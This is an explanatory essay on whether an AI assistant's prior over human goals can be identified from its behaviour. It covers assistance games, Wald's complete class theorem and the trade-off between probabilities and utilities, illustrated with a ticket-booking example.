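# Whether a trained network's prior over human goals can be identified from its behaviour

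## What would it mean for an AI assistant to have a prior over human goals?

An AI assistant acts for people whose wishes it knows only in part. Someone types "book me a ticket to Leeds on Friday" and leaves out whether price or speed matters more. Bayesian decision theory, the mathematical account of choice under uncertainty, describes one way to handle such a request well. The assistant starts with a probability for each thing the person might want, revises those probabilities as evidence comes in, and picks the action that does best on average. The starting probabilities are its prior over human goals. Designers of some assistants specify this prior explicitly. Nobody writes one into a large neural network that learns from text and human feedback, but researchers still describe such networks as having priors. Whether that description has a definite meaning depends on how "prior" is defined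 and on how much the evidence about a network can show.

### Policies, utilities and beliefs

A *policy* is the rule a system uses to turn what it has observed into actions. It covers every situation the system could meet, including the many that never come up, so a log of past behaviour shows only part of it. The *goal parameter*, written θ (theta), is a label for what the human wants. Each value of θ has its own *utility function*, which gives every outcome a number for how good it is for a person with that goal. An assistant that does not know θ can still rank its actions by *expected utility*, which is the average of an action's utility across the possible goals, weighted by the probability of each goal.

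A *prior over goals* is a probability distribution over θ before the human has given any evidence. When evidence arrives, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a *posterior*, the distribution after the evidence. The rule is to multiply each goal's prior probability by the chance that a person with that goal would have behaved as observed, and then to rescale the results so that they sum to one:

P(θ | evidence) = P(evidence | θ) · P(θ) / P(evidence)

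Suppose half of all travellers want the cheap ticket and half want the fast one. In their first message, 80% of those who want the cheap ticket mention price, compared with 20% of the others. If a traveller mentions price, multiplying each prior probability by its likelihood gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for cheap and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for fast, so the posterior probability that the traveller wants the cheap ticket is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. A policy is *Bayes-optimal* under a given prior if no other policy has higher expected utility when the assistant updates that prior by Bayes' rule.

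### The assistance game

The usual formal setting for these ideas is the assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined it as a game between a human and a robot who act in a shared world. Play begins with a random draw of a starting state and a reward parameter, θ, from a distribution that both players know. Only the human sees θ. At each step both players act, observe each other's action and receive the same reward, which depends on θ. Neither is rewarded for teaching or learning as such, but both activities can increase the shared reward because a robot that knows more about θ can choose better actions.

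The definition of this game includes the prior over θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that in at least one optimal pair of policies, the robot acts only on the current state of the world and its current belief about θ, so it can discard the rest of the history. If someone builds a robot by solving such a game, we can find its prior in the game's definition.

An assistant's prior can affect whether it helps with the right goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a human and a robot stacking blocks to build one of two shapes. The robot interprets each human move as if the human were working alone. If the human wants a particular one of the two shapes, and the robot initially assigns a probability above two thirds to the other, no move the human can make will stop the robot from building the wrong one.

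Some versions of the assistance game don't specify a prior. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets the human's preferences follow any sequence fixed before play starts. It proves that, over a long run, the players earn at least about 63% of the total reward that the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. So an assistant can be guaranteed to perform well without being given a prior over the human's goals.

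The safety argument depends on the assistant being uncertain about θ. An assistant that is sure of θ has nothing to learn about goals from the human, but an unsure one can expect to do better by *deference* (asking, waiting or accepting correction instead of acting on its own estimate). This is because the human knows θ and the two share the reward. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proved a version of this for a robot that can disable its own off switch, assuming the human is good at choosing what serves their own preferences.

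### A booking assistant

A small example shows exactly how probability and deference are related. A booking assistant serves a user who wants either the cheap ticket or the fast one. The right booking is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. The assistant can also ask first, which always reveals the goal and leads to the right booking. Asking takes up some of the user's time and patience, which lowers the value by 3, so asking is worth 7 under either goal. A booking is final, with no refunds or second tries.

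| | User wants cheap | User wants fast |
|---|---|---|
| Book the cheap ticket | 10 | 0 |
| Book the fast ticket | 0 | 10 |
| Ask, then book | 7 | 7 |

If p is the assistant's probability that the user wants the cheap ticket, then booking the cheap ticket has expected utility 10p, booking the fast one has 10(1 − p), and asking has 7 whatever p is. Asking is better than booking the cheap ticket when 10p < 7, and better than booking the fast one when 10(1 − p) < 7. An assistant with these utilities therefore asks exactly when p is between 0.3 and 0.7, with a tie at each end. Asking is 2 points better than either booking at p = 0.5, but 2 points worse than booking the cheap ticket at p = 0.9. The traveller's mention of price raised p from 0.5 to 0.8, so the assistant would have asked before that message and would book the cheap ticket after it.

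Designers of software assistants have long used this structure. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied it to LookOut, a program that read a user's email in Microsoft Outlook and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted a calendar entry and used it to decide whether to do nothing, ask, or go ahead. The expected utility of each option is linear in that probability, and asking is typically best over a middle range.

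Language-model assistants now face the same choice. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built one that asks only if it estimates that asking, despite its drawbacks, is worth more than acting at once. Their experiments also show why the thresholds above require the booking to be final. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, the assistant asked fewer questions, because it could also learn what they wanted from their corrections.

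OpenAI gives its models a verbal form of the rule. According to the text in *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such specifications, an assistant should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking for more input. The text includes a financial transaction as an example of a mistake that is hard to reverse. The instruction doesn't supply utilities or probabilities, so a model that follows it must get them from somewhere else or behave as though it had.

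### Three meanings of "the network's prior"

A trained network in the assistant's place would take in the user's messages and output a booking or a question. People who speak of its prior may mean any of three things.

An assistant's prior over human goals may mean the *training distribution over goals*: how often the trainers sampled each goal while training the network. If 60% of the simulated users in training wanted the cheap ticket, the prior probability of that goal is 0.6. Anyone with the training records can look this up without running the network. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* why the word "prior" is apt. In the ideal case, training on tasks sampled with certain frequencies yields a system that behaves like a Bayesian with those frequencies as its prior. Whoever assembles the data determines the frequencies, deliberately or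 by accident. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, sampled goals from a dataset of Minecraft houses. Horvitz first trained LookOut's classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar, though the share in a real inbox may differ.

A *represented prior* is a prior encoded in an internal state that helps cause the system's choices. The state has to correspond to probabilities over goals, and changing it has to change the system's behaviour in the way that changing those probabilities would. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant has explicit beliefs of this kind, but they are held in a program around the language model. The program keeps a weighted list of candidate intentions, written in English, revises it after each message and computes the assistant's decision from those weights.

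Evidence of a prior is harder to find inside a network, and the best available example concerns words rather than goals. The last layer of a language model converts internal activity into scores for the next word. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) identifies a direction in that layer that encodes how common each word is in the training text. Weakening the direction's influence while the model ran improved its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems. The network therefore contains a quantity that looks like a prior and affects the output, but the result has no bearing on what the network's users want.

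An *as-if prior* is one that an observer attributes to a system only because it rationalises the system's behaviour. To *rationalise* a policy is to find a prior and utilities under which that policy is Bayes-optimal, whatever actually produced it. Researchers also infer priors of this sort, in a looser sense, from the probabilities a model gives to its answers. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, showed language models random strings of letters and asked by how many places a cipher had shifted the text. A random string gives no reason to prefer any of the 26 possible answers, but each model favoured some answers in its own pattern, which Cheng and colleagues summarise as a prior. They say explicitly that this prior is not an object stored in the model.

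Other papers are less careful. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) states that language models "inherently encode a prior" over a coin's chance of landing heads, because their outputs lean towards heads. "Encode" implies a represented prior, but the lean supports only an as-if one. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a model to ask about details missing from requests for images, and they describe what it finally writes as the best response to "its own implicit estimate" of the user's utility. The training rewarded the model for recovering missing details, which did not require an estimate of anybody's utility. The method worked (76 participants got closer matches to reference images, with fewer questions), but this does not show that the model had such an estimate. Horvitz is more guarded,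 writing that a designer who sets LookOut's thresholds by hand, without computing expected values, has "implicitly assumed" an expected-utility model.

In the booking assistant example, the training distribution, the as-if prior and the represented prior can all differ. Suppose 60% of the users in training wanted a cheap booking, and the network asks a question whenever a request contains no hint. Given the payoffs in the table, this behaviour is consistent with any as-if prior from 0.3 to 0.7. The network may have no represented prior at all, since it could have learned only the rule that a request without hints gets a question. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) makes the general point that agents trained to be Bayes-optimal might compute beliefs internally, but need not.

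### Identifiability

A quantity is *identifiable* from some data if the data fix it uniquely. It is *non-identifiable* if two values of it predict the same data. Two lines of arithmetic are enough for an example:

- Given only x + y = 10, x is non-identifiable: it could be 6, with y = 4, or 9, with y = 1.
- Given also x − y = 2, x is identifiable: it must be 6.

Measuring the sum again, or more precisely, does not help with the first line, because the problem is the kind of data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for methods that infer a reward function from human behaviour or judgements, and finds that several reward functions often fit equally well even with unlimited data.

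Cheng and colleagues' method has the same structure as the sum. They model a network's preference among answers as a shared term, which is the prior, plus a term for the evidence in the particular prompt, plus noise. Raising the shared term and lowering every evidence term by the same amount does not change the fit to the data. They get a definite prior because they treat the evidence terms as known. That assumption is safe for random strings, which contain no evidence, but for prompts with real content, the accuracy of the inferred prior depends on the accuracy of the assumed evidence terms.

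In the booking example, the assistant asks when it has no hint, which is consistent with any p from 0.3 to 0.7. Observing more of the policy narrows this range. Suppose the assistant books the cheap ticket after a hint that users who want the cheap ticket are four times as likely to give as users who want the fast one. The hint multiplies the odds on "cheap" by four, and the assistant books cheap only if the odds are at least 7 to 3. The odds before the hint were therefore at least 7 to 12, so p is at least about 0.37. Testing hints of every strength would narrow the range to a single number.

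But this calculation assumed the payoffs 10, 0 and 7 and the strength of each hint. A trained network doesn't come with a table of these values. Even an investigator who knew the network's entire policy, meaning its reply to every message a user might send, would have to get the utilities from elsewhere. The question is which priors remain possible given the policy alone.

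## When can a policy be described as the choice of a Bayesian?

Before asking which priors fit a policy, we need to know whether any prior fits it. The statistician Abraham Wald answered this question in the 1940s for a broad class of problems with known utilities. Roughly speaking, some prior fits a policy unless another policy does better no matter what the human wants.

Statisticians call this result the complete class theorem. *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* (Kuzmics, 2017) dates it to 1947, and *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1951) deals with the finite case. Abram Demski's *Complete Class* (abramdemski, 2018) presented it to readers interested in AI alignment as a foundation for Bayesian decision theory. Better-known arguments for that theory show that a non-Bayesian would lose money in certain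 hypothetical bets. Demski preferred the theorem because it shows that another policy would do better in the decision the agent actually faces.

### Risk, dominance and admissibility

Statisticians usually work with losses instead of utilities. The *risk* of a policy δ under a goal θ is its average loss when θ is what the human wants:

R(θ, δ) = E[L(θ, δ(x))]

Here x is the evidence the human gives, L is the loss from the resulting action, and the average is over the evidence and any randomness in the policy. Loss is negative utility, so low risk means high expected utility. We can therefore keep using utilities in the booking example, where higher numbers are better.

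With two possible goals, we can plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its expected utilities under each goal. If the first coordinate is for users who want the cheap ticket and the second is for users who want the fast one, then booking the cheap ticket is at (10, 0), booking the fast one is at (0, 10) and asking is at (7, 7).

One policy *dominates* another if it does at least as well under every goal and better under at least one. A policy is *admissible* if no policy dominates it. Admissibility is a weak requirement. In this example, always booking the cheap ticket is admissible even if nearly every user wants speed, because no other policy earns the full 10 from users who want the cheap ticket.

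The comparison includes policies that randomise. Demski gives an example with three actions worth (1, 10), (2, 2) and (10, 1) in two possible worlds. No single action dominates (2, 2), because each of the other two does worse in one of the worlds. But tossing a fair coin to choose between those two has an expected value of 5.5 in both worlds, so (2, 2) is not admissible.

### The theorem and its proof

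Rougier (2015) states in *Statistical Decision Theory* that if there are finitely many goals, actions and possible pieces of evidence, a policy is admissible if and only if it is Bayes-optimal for some prior that gives every goal a positive probability.

Such a Bayes-optimal policy is admissible. If another policy dominated it, that policy would do at least as well under each goal and better under at least one, so its average across the goals would be higher. The original policy would then not be Bayes-optimal.

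Starting from an admissible policy and finding a prior for it is harder. The points of all available policies, including randomised ones, form a *convex* set, meaning that the set contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. This is because tossing a weighted coin to choose between two policies gives a point on the segment between theirs. In a finite problem, the set is a solid shape with flat faces and a finite number of corners.

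The points that would dominate the admissible policy's point, v, also form a convex set, and none of them is achievable because v is admissible. A flat boundary, called a *separating hyperplane*, always exists between two convex sets that do not overlap. It is a line with two goals and a plane with three. Here it touches the achievable set at v, because there are dominating points arbitrarily close to v.

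The hyperplane's *normal vector*, a, is an arrow at right angles to it, pointing away from the achievable set. It has one entry per goal. For every achievable point r,

a₁r₁ + … + aₖrₖ ≤ a₁v₁ + … + aₖvₖ

The entries of a cannot be negative, because the dominating points extend without limit towards higher utility under each goal, and a negative entry would put some of them on the wrong side of the hyperplane. Dividing the entries by their sum therefore gives a probability distribution over goals. With that distribution as the prior, the inequality means that no policy has higher expected utility than the one at v.

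The prior comes entirely from the shape of the achievable set and the position of v. The proof uses no facts about the internals of the system that follows the policy.

### The range of priors at a corner

Without evidence, the achievable points in the booking example fill a triangle with corners at (10, 0), (0, 10) and (7, 7). The line x + y = 14 touches the triangle only at (7, 7), the point for asking. Dividing the line's normal vector, (1, 1), by the sum of its entries gives a prior of 0.5 on each goal.

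Other lines also touch the triangle at that corner. We can pivot the line until it lies along the edge between asking and booking the cheap ticket, where its normal vector is (7, 3), or along the edge between asking and booking the fast one, where its normal vector is (3, 7). Scaling each vector so its entries sum to one gives priors with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 for the cheap ticket, the same thresholds as before. Asking is Bayes-optimal for every prior between these two, inclusive.

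A policy in the middle of an edge determines the prior exactly. For example, an assistant that tosses a coin between asking and booking the cheap ticket is at the point (8.5, 3.5). This policy is optimal only if the prior is 0.7, because that is the only prior at which the two actions have the same expected payoff.

If asking lowers the value of the booking by c, the priors that support asking run from c/10 to 1 − c/10, so the range narrows as c grows. At c = 5, the only such prior is 0.5. At c = 6, asking is worth (4, 4) and tossing a coin between the two bookings is worth (5, 5), so asking is no longer admissible. No prior supports it either, because booking the likelier ticket always has an expected utility of at least 5. Uncertainty about the user's goal therefore can't explain why an assistant with these payoffs would ask.

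The theorem applies to whole policies, so evidence matters too. Suppose again that 80% of the users who want the cheap ticket mention price, compared with 20% of the others. The assistant now needs a response to each kind of message. Leaving aside randomisation, there are nine possible policies, and five are admissible:

| If the user mentions price | If not | Value if user wants cheap | Value if user wants fast | Priors on "cheap" that support it |
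|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book cheap | Book cheap | 10 | 0 | 0.90 to 1 |
| Book cheap | Ask | 9.4 | 5.6 | 0.63 to 0.90 |
| Book cheap | Book fast | 8 | 8 | 0.37 to 0.63 |
| Ask | Book fast | 5.6 | 9.4 | 0.10 to 0.37 |
| Book fast | Book fast | 0 | 10 | 0 to 0.10 |

Always asking is not in the table because no prior makes asking best after both messages. Asking is best only while the odds on "cheap" are between 3/7 and 7/3, and the top of that range is less than six times the bottom. The odds after a mention of price are 16 times the odds after no mention, so they cannot both fall in the range. Always asking is still worth (7, 7), but following the hint without asking is worth (8, 8).

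According to *On Experiments* (2025), choosing a particular admissible algorithm is equivalent to choosing a prior and minimising average risk under it. The table shows a looser correspondence, in which a prior usually determines one policy but each policy is compatible with a range of priors.

### What the theorem takes as given

Whether one policy dominates another depends on the utilities. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, point out that a dominated rule fails only under the loss function the analyst declared. The analyst of a trained network is usually an outsider. If the analyst assumes a penalty of 6 for asking a question, but the network's trainers hardly minded questions, the apparent failure may come from the analyst's assumed utilities.

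The theorem also takes the likelihoods (80% and 20% in the example) as given. Demski shows how to avoid this assumption by making the evidence part of the unknown state. The example then has four states instead of two, because each goal can come with or without a mention of price. The hyperplane gives a probability for each state, and the likelihoods follow from those probabilities.

This helps Demski, who wants to justify probabilistic reasoning without first assuming any probabilities about the world. But it makes a network's prior harder to infer. Suppose a policy books the cheap ticket after a mention of price and the fast one otherwise. The given likelihoods restricted its prior on "cheap" to between 0.37 and 0.63, but without them the prior can be anything strictly between 0 and 1. Even 0.99 fits if everyone who wants the cheap ticket mentions price and nobody else does. Always asking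 also becomes admissible again, because it is Bayes-optimal if both goals are equally likely and users mention price equally often whichever ticket they want.

A policy can be Bayes-optimal but inadmissible if the prior gives some goal zero probability. Suppose the prior gives zero probability to wanting the fast ticket, and only users who want it write "I'm in a hurry". Under this prior the message never arrives, so any response to it is equally good. A policy that responds by booking the cheap ticket can therefore be Bayes-optimal, even though it would be dominated by the same policy changed to book the fast ticket in response to that message.

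Conversely, some admissible policies are Bayes-optimal only under a prior that gives a goal zero probability. Demski's essay originally overlooked this, and Jessica Taylor, posting as jessicata, supplied a counterexample in the comments. A forecaster states a probability f that a coin will land heads, and loses the square of the distance between f and the result (1 for heads, 0 for tails). The coin either always lands heads or always lands tails. Forecasting 0 is admissible, because every other forecast does worse if the coin always lands tails. But if the forecaster's prior probability of heads is ε, then moving the forecast from 0 to f changes the expected loss by

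f² − 2εf

For any positive ε, this is negative when f is small enough, so raising the forecast a little improves it. Only ε = 0 supports a forecast of 0. Geometrically, the hyperplane at that point is parallel to one of the axes, and its normal vector has a zero entry.

Demski agreed and corrected the theorem, but suspected that the original version still held for a finite set of actions. Rougier's version of the theorem confirms this. In a finite problem, the achievable set has corners and flat faces, which leave room to tilt the hyperplane away from the axis. Taylor's forecaster can choose any number between 0 and 1, so the edge of the achievable set is a smooth curve, which leaves no such room. A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum reply length has finitely many possible replies, so this exception arises only if the list of goals is infinite.

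There may well be infinitely many possible human goals, since even the amount someone would pay to arrive an hour earlier can vary continuously. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, explain that Wald's theorems for infinite problems rely on strong assumptions about compactness and continuity. Without these assumptions, some admissible policies are not Bayes-optimal under any prior. Statisticians have handled such cases with sequences of priors, or with "improper" priors whose total weight is infinite.

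Duanmu and colleagues remove the assumptions by allowing *infinitesimal* probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. They prove that a policy is admissible exactly when it is Bayes-optimal, among ordinary policies, under a prior that gives every goal at least an infinitesimal weight. For Taylor's forecaster, if ε is infinitesimal, f² − 2εf is positive for every ordinary positive f, so 0 is the best ordinary forecast even though the prior doesn't rule out heads.

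### Networks that are dominated

A trained network's policy may be inadmissible, in which case it has no exact as-if prior for the utilities in question. Even reasonable rules can be inadmissible. Polson and Zantedeschi discuss a forecaster who predicts the next toss of a coin from the share of heads so far. The forecasts approach the truth as tosses accumulate, but after three heads in three tosses the forecaster gives tails zero probability, and under the usual logarithmic scoring rule the penalty is infinite if tails comes up. Adding half a head and half a tail to the count changes the forecast to 87.5% heads, and the adjusted rule dominates the original whatever the coin's true bias.

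Proving that a policy is admissible can also be difficult. Duanmu and colleagues mention that the admissibility of the Graybill–Deal estimator, a well-known formula for combining two sets of measurements, was still an open question after decades of study. Rougier points out that a statistician may reasonably keep using an inadmissible rule if nobody knows which rule dominates it, and that the definition of dominance ignores how much computation a rule needs. Both points apply to a large network, because a policy that dominates the network's may exist mathematically without anyone being able to find it or having enough computing power to run it.

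Even small mistakes rule out an exact fit. Suppose the booking assistant, in the version without evidence, asks 99% of the time and otherwise books a ticket at random. Its point is (6.98, 6.98), just below the corner at (7, 7). This policy isn't optimal under any prior, but under any prior from 0.3 to 0.7 its expected utility is only 0.02 below the best possible. An investigator could reasonably call these approximate as-if priors, though the range depends on how large a shortfall the investigator accepts. Accepting a shortfall of 0.5 widens the range to roughly 0.25 to 0.75.

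### Leaving the utility free

If an investigator can choose the utility function as well as the prior, every policy can be described as Bayes-optimal. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature twitching on the ground, whose utility function may return 1 if the creature does whatever it in fact does in each situation. For any policy, the investigator can likewise assign utility 1 to each action the policy might take, given what it has observed so far, and 0 to any other action, so that the policy always gets the maximum utility.

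With this utility, asking is optimal even when it costs the user 6, and booking the fast ticket for everyone who requests the cheap one is optimal too. The utility doesn't depend on θ, so every prior fits equally well, whether it puts all its probability on one goal or splits it evenly between both. Every network is therefore Bayes-optimal for *some* prior and *some* utility, so knowing this about a network gives no information about its uncertainty over human goals.

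An investigator can exclude this trivial utility by requiring utility to depend on what the user ends up with, such as the ticket and the time spent. The claim is then informative again, but it still doesn't determine the prior, because rescaling the utilities can offset a change in the prior and leave every choice the same.

### Rationalising a choice and producing it

Even when the utilities are fixed, an as-if prior may not describe how a system makes its choices. Taylor raised this objection too, in response to another use of the same geometry by Demski. If each axis stands for a person instead of a goal, the normal vector gives each person a weight. Any outcome that is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning nobody can gain without someone else losing, then maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Taylor replied that this only rationalises the outcome, and that people can reach it by a procedure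 without such weights.

Taylor's example is Nash bargaining, which selects the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains over having no agreement. Suppose two people can agree on any point on the line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). Nash bargaining selects (5, 5). Equal weights rationalise this choice, but also every other point on the line. Now suppose the first person's possible gains double, so the line runs from (20, 0) to (0, 10). Nash bargaining selects (10, 5), and the weights that rationalise it are one third and two thirds. The weights have changed only because the options did. Someone who gave both people equal weight would have chosen (20, 0).

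Taylor added that the point "also works as a criticism of Bayesianism". Demski replied, "I basically agree with this criticism", and asked what alternative to Bayesian decision theory the analogy would lead to.

The criticism does carry over to priors, as Wald's own minmax rule shows. The rule selects the policy with the best worst case without using a prior, but Kuzmics shows that someone who follows it still chooses as if maximising expected utility. In the table of booking policies, minmax selects the one worth (8, 8), as a Bayesian would with any prior from 0.37 to 0.63.

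This match holds only if the assistant chooses its whole policy before it sees any evidence. If it waits for the message and then picks the reply with the best worst case, it will always ask, since asking guarantees 7 and booking either ticket guarantees nothing. As we have seen, no prior supports that policy. *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2020) describes a similar contrast among investors who are averse to unknown probabilities. Investors who know the price when they decide may refuse to trade over a wide interval of prices, which no expected-utility maximiser would do. But if they trade through limit orders, which set their terms in advance, their behaviour is indistinguishable from an expected-utility maximiser's.

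The economist Nehring (2016) argues that the proper function of theorems that represent choices as the maximisation of some quantity is to redescribe a class of behaviours compactly, not to explain them. An as-if prior may therefore stop fitting when the payoffs change. Suppose the assistant can't ask and gets no hints. With equal payoffs, minmax books each ticket half the time, and the prior that fits is 0.5. If the right booking becomes worth 30 to users who want the fast ticket, minmax books the cheap one three-quarters of the time, which guarantees 7.5 under either goal. The only prior that fits is now 0.75 on "cheap", although the assistant has learned nothing about what users want. A Bayesian whose prior was still 0.5 would book the fast ticket every time.

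## Why can very different priors produce the same behaviour?

Suppose one booking assistant thinks the user is equally likely to want the cheap ticket or the fast one, and another is 99% sure that the user wants the cheap one. With suitable utilities, the two assistants behave identically in every situation, asking the same questions, making the same bookings and changing their plans after the same messages. These utilities can be less contrived than the ones that make a twitching creature optimal. Both assistants care only about whether the user gets the right ticket and whether the assistant had to ask, but they differ in how much they think getting the right ticket matters for each kind of user.

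### Trading probability against utility

In symbols, an assistant with prior p and utility function u gives each action a the expected utility

EU(a) = Σ p(θ) · u(a, θ)

The prior and the utility affect this sum only through their product. Take any other prior q that gives positive probability to the same goals, and define new utilities by

u′(a, θ) = [p(θ) / q(θ)] · u(a, θ)

Then q(θ) · u′(a, θ) equals p(θ) · u(a, θ) for every action and every goal, because q cancels. Every action keeps its old expected utility, so the assistant's choices stay the same. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives this derivation and concludes that a uniform prior describes the same choices as well as any prior an investigator starts with.

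In the booking example, moving the prior on "cheap" from 0.5 to 0.99 means multiplying the utilities for users who want the cheap ticket by 0.5/0.99, or about 0.505, and the utilities for users who want the fast ticket by 0.5/0.01, or 50.

| | Unsure assistant: user wants cheap | Unsure assistant: user wants fast | Confident assistant: user wants cheap | Confident assistant: user wants fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
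| Prior probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Book the cheap ticket | 10 | 0 | 5.05 | 0 |
| Book the fast ticket | 0 | 10 | 0 | 500 |
| Ask, then book | 7 | 7 | 3.54 | 350 |

For the confident assistant, asking is worth 0.99 × 3.54 + 0.01 × 350 = 7, booking the cheap ticket is worth 0.99 × 5.05 = 5, and booking the fast one is worth 0.01 × 500 = 5. The three options have the same values for the unsure assistant. The confident assistant asks even though it has hardly any doubt about what the user wants, because it treats the wrong booking as 99 times worse for a user who wants speed than for one who wants to save money.

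With the original payoffs, if the assistant asked a question, its prior had to be between 0.3 and 0.7. Without a fixed scale for each goal, the prior could be anything strictly between 0 and 1. The *stakes* under a goal are the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong booking. The assistant's choices depend on the probability of "cheap" times the stakes under "cheap", divided by the same product for "fast". Its behaviour can still reveal this ratio, which is 1 for both assistants.

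Demski makes the same point in *Policy Alignment* with an imaginary agent that values only love and appears to ignore all evidence that love isn't real. Its choices could come from being nearly certain that love is real, or from thinking that love may well be an illusion and not caring what happens if it is.

Offering the assistants a new option doesn't make them behave differently, because its utility under each goal can also differ between them. If a flexible ticket is worth 8 under either goal to the unsure assistant, it would be worth about 4.04 to the confident one under the goal it thinks likely and 400 under the other, and both would value the ticket at 8 overall.

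Behaviour also doesn't determine the zero point of each goal's utilities. Adding 1,000 to every utility under "fast" raises every action's expected utility by the same amount, so it changes no choice. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) proves a general version of this for preferences that compare actions only within each state of the world. Such preferences don't identify the probabilities, and even someone who knew the state could recover the utilities only up to an added constant of this kind.

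Rescaling fails only when q gives zero probability to a goal that affects the original assistant's choices, because no finite utility can make up for that zero. An investigator can still give positive probability to a goal that p rules out, by supposing that the assistant considers every action equally good under that goal.

### Why learning does not separate them

It may seem that the confident assistant would give itself away once evidence came in, since it has so much further to move. But evidence x enters through its likelihood, P(x | θ), which multiplies both versions in the same way:

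Σ P(x | θ) · p(θ) · u(a, θ) = Σ P(x | θ) · q(θ) · u′(a, θ)

Each assistant calculates its expected utility after the evidence by dividing its side by the total probability it gave to x. The two totals differ, but each is the same for all actions, so dividing by it doesn't change how the assistant ranks them.

In the earlier example, a mention of price raises the unsure assistant's probability for "cheap" to 0.8, so it values booking cheap at 8, booking fast at 2 and asking at 7. The confident assistant's probability rises to about 0.997, and its values are 5.04, 1.26 and 4.41, each 63% of the unsure assistant's. Both book the cheap ticket.

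If the user doesn't mention price, the unsure assistant's probability that the user wants the cheap ticket drops to 0.2, with values of 2, 8 and 7. The confident assistant's probability drops only to 0.96, with values of 4.85, 19.42 and 16.99. Both assistants therefore book the fast ticket, even though the confident one is still almost sure that the user wants the cheap one.

Each message multiplies both assistants' odds on "cheap" by the same factor, so the confident assistant's odds are always 99 times the other's. The two also agree on a message's value before it arrives, since both value the policy of following the hint at 8. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler (1991) state the general result that two such descriptions of one agent, when updated by Bayes' rule, lead to different posteriors but the same preferences. Testing an assistant with hints of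 every strength therefore determines only the ratio, though it would have determined the prior if the payoffs were known.

A related difficulty affects research on language models. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) analyses a statistical model of their choices that has separate parameters for beliefs and utilities. Choices under uncertainty provide only weak evidence about either set of parameters, even though the statistical model fixes the utility of the worst outcome at 0 and that of the best at 1.

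### Rubin's weights, and dollars and yen

The statistician Herman Rubin published this result in 1987, in a paper whose title refers to the "non-separability of utility from prior". In *Prior Bayes* (2011), Rubin dates the underlying theorem to 1947, the year of Wald's complete class theorem.

Wechsler (1991), in *Rationality in Rubin's Sense*, describes Rubin's project as an attempt to find a consistent alternative to Bayesian behaviour by assuming as little as possible. Rubin's axioms concern which action, or random mixture of actions, someone chooses from each available set. One of them, which Rubin called "nature isn't against you", requires a person who faces a randomly selected problem to make the same choice in it as if the others did not exist. For each known state of the world i, the axioms yield a utility function Uᵢ, with an arbitrary unit and zero point. When the state is unknown,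 they imply that the person maximises a weighted sum:

U = Σ wᵢ · Uᵢ

Rubin therefore derived Bayesian behaviour without a prior, because the weights need not be probabilities. Even if the person does have a prior πᵢ, each weight is πᵢ multiplied by a factor αᵢ that depends on the unit of utility in that state, and we can infer only the product from the person's choices. Rubin did not see this as a defect, since on this view someone who maximises the weighted sum is behaving as a Bayesian whether or not anyone can separate πᵢ from αᵢ.

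Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane gave the best-known illustration in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990). An agent is unsure whether a dollar will be worth 100, 125 or 150 yen. The agent's utility is linear in money, and the agent is indifferent between three bets, each of which pays one dollar at a different one of these exchange rates. If a dollar is equally valuable to the agent at all three rates, the agent must assign each rate a probability of one third.

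But an observer who counts in yen sees the same agent as indifferent between 100 yen in the first state, 125 in the second and 150 in the third. If it is a yen that is equally valuable in all three states, the probabilities must satisfy

100 · p₁ = 125 · p₂ = 150 · p₃

which gives 0.405, 0.324 and 0.270. The agent's preferences are the same in both cases, and so is the rule that a unit of money has a constant value. The probabilities differ only because of the choice of currency.

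### What Savage's axioms leave open

This seems to contradict Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem, which derives probabilities from preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, if an agent's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, a unique probability function represents the agent's confidence in each state. Two of the axioms seem to rule out rescaling. P3, or state neutrality, requires the agent to rank outcomes the same way in every state. P4 requires that the agent's choice of which event to bet on not depend on the size of the prize.

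These axioms do rule out some kinds of state-dependent utility. Karni and Schmeidler give the example of a walker who prefers to have an umbrella in the rain but not in the sun, which violates P3. Their example of violating P4 is someone who buys life insurance and values money at face value if alive, but at its square root if dead. Suppose this person can bet on an event that has a probability of 1/20 and occurs only if they live, or on one that has a probability of 1/3 and occurs only if they die. For a prize of $100, the first bet is worth 100/20 = 5 and the second 10/3, or about 3.3, so they prefer the first. For a prize of $25, the first is worth 1.25 and the second about 1.67, so they prefer the second.

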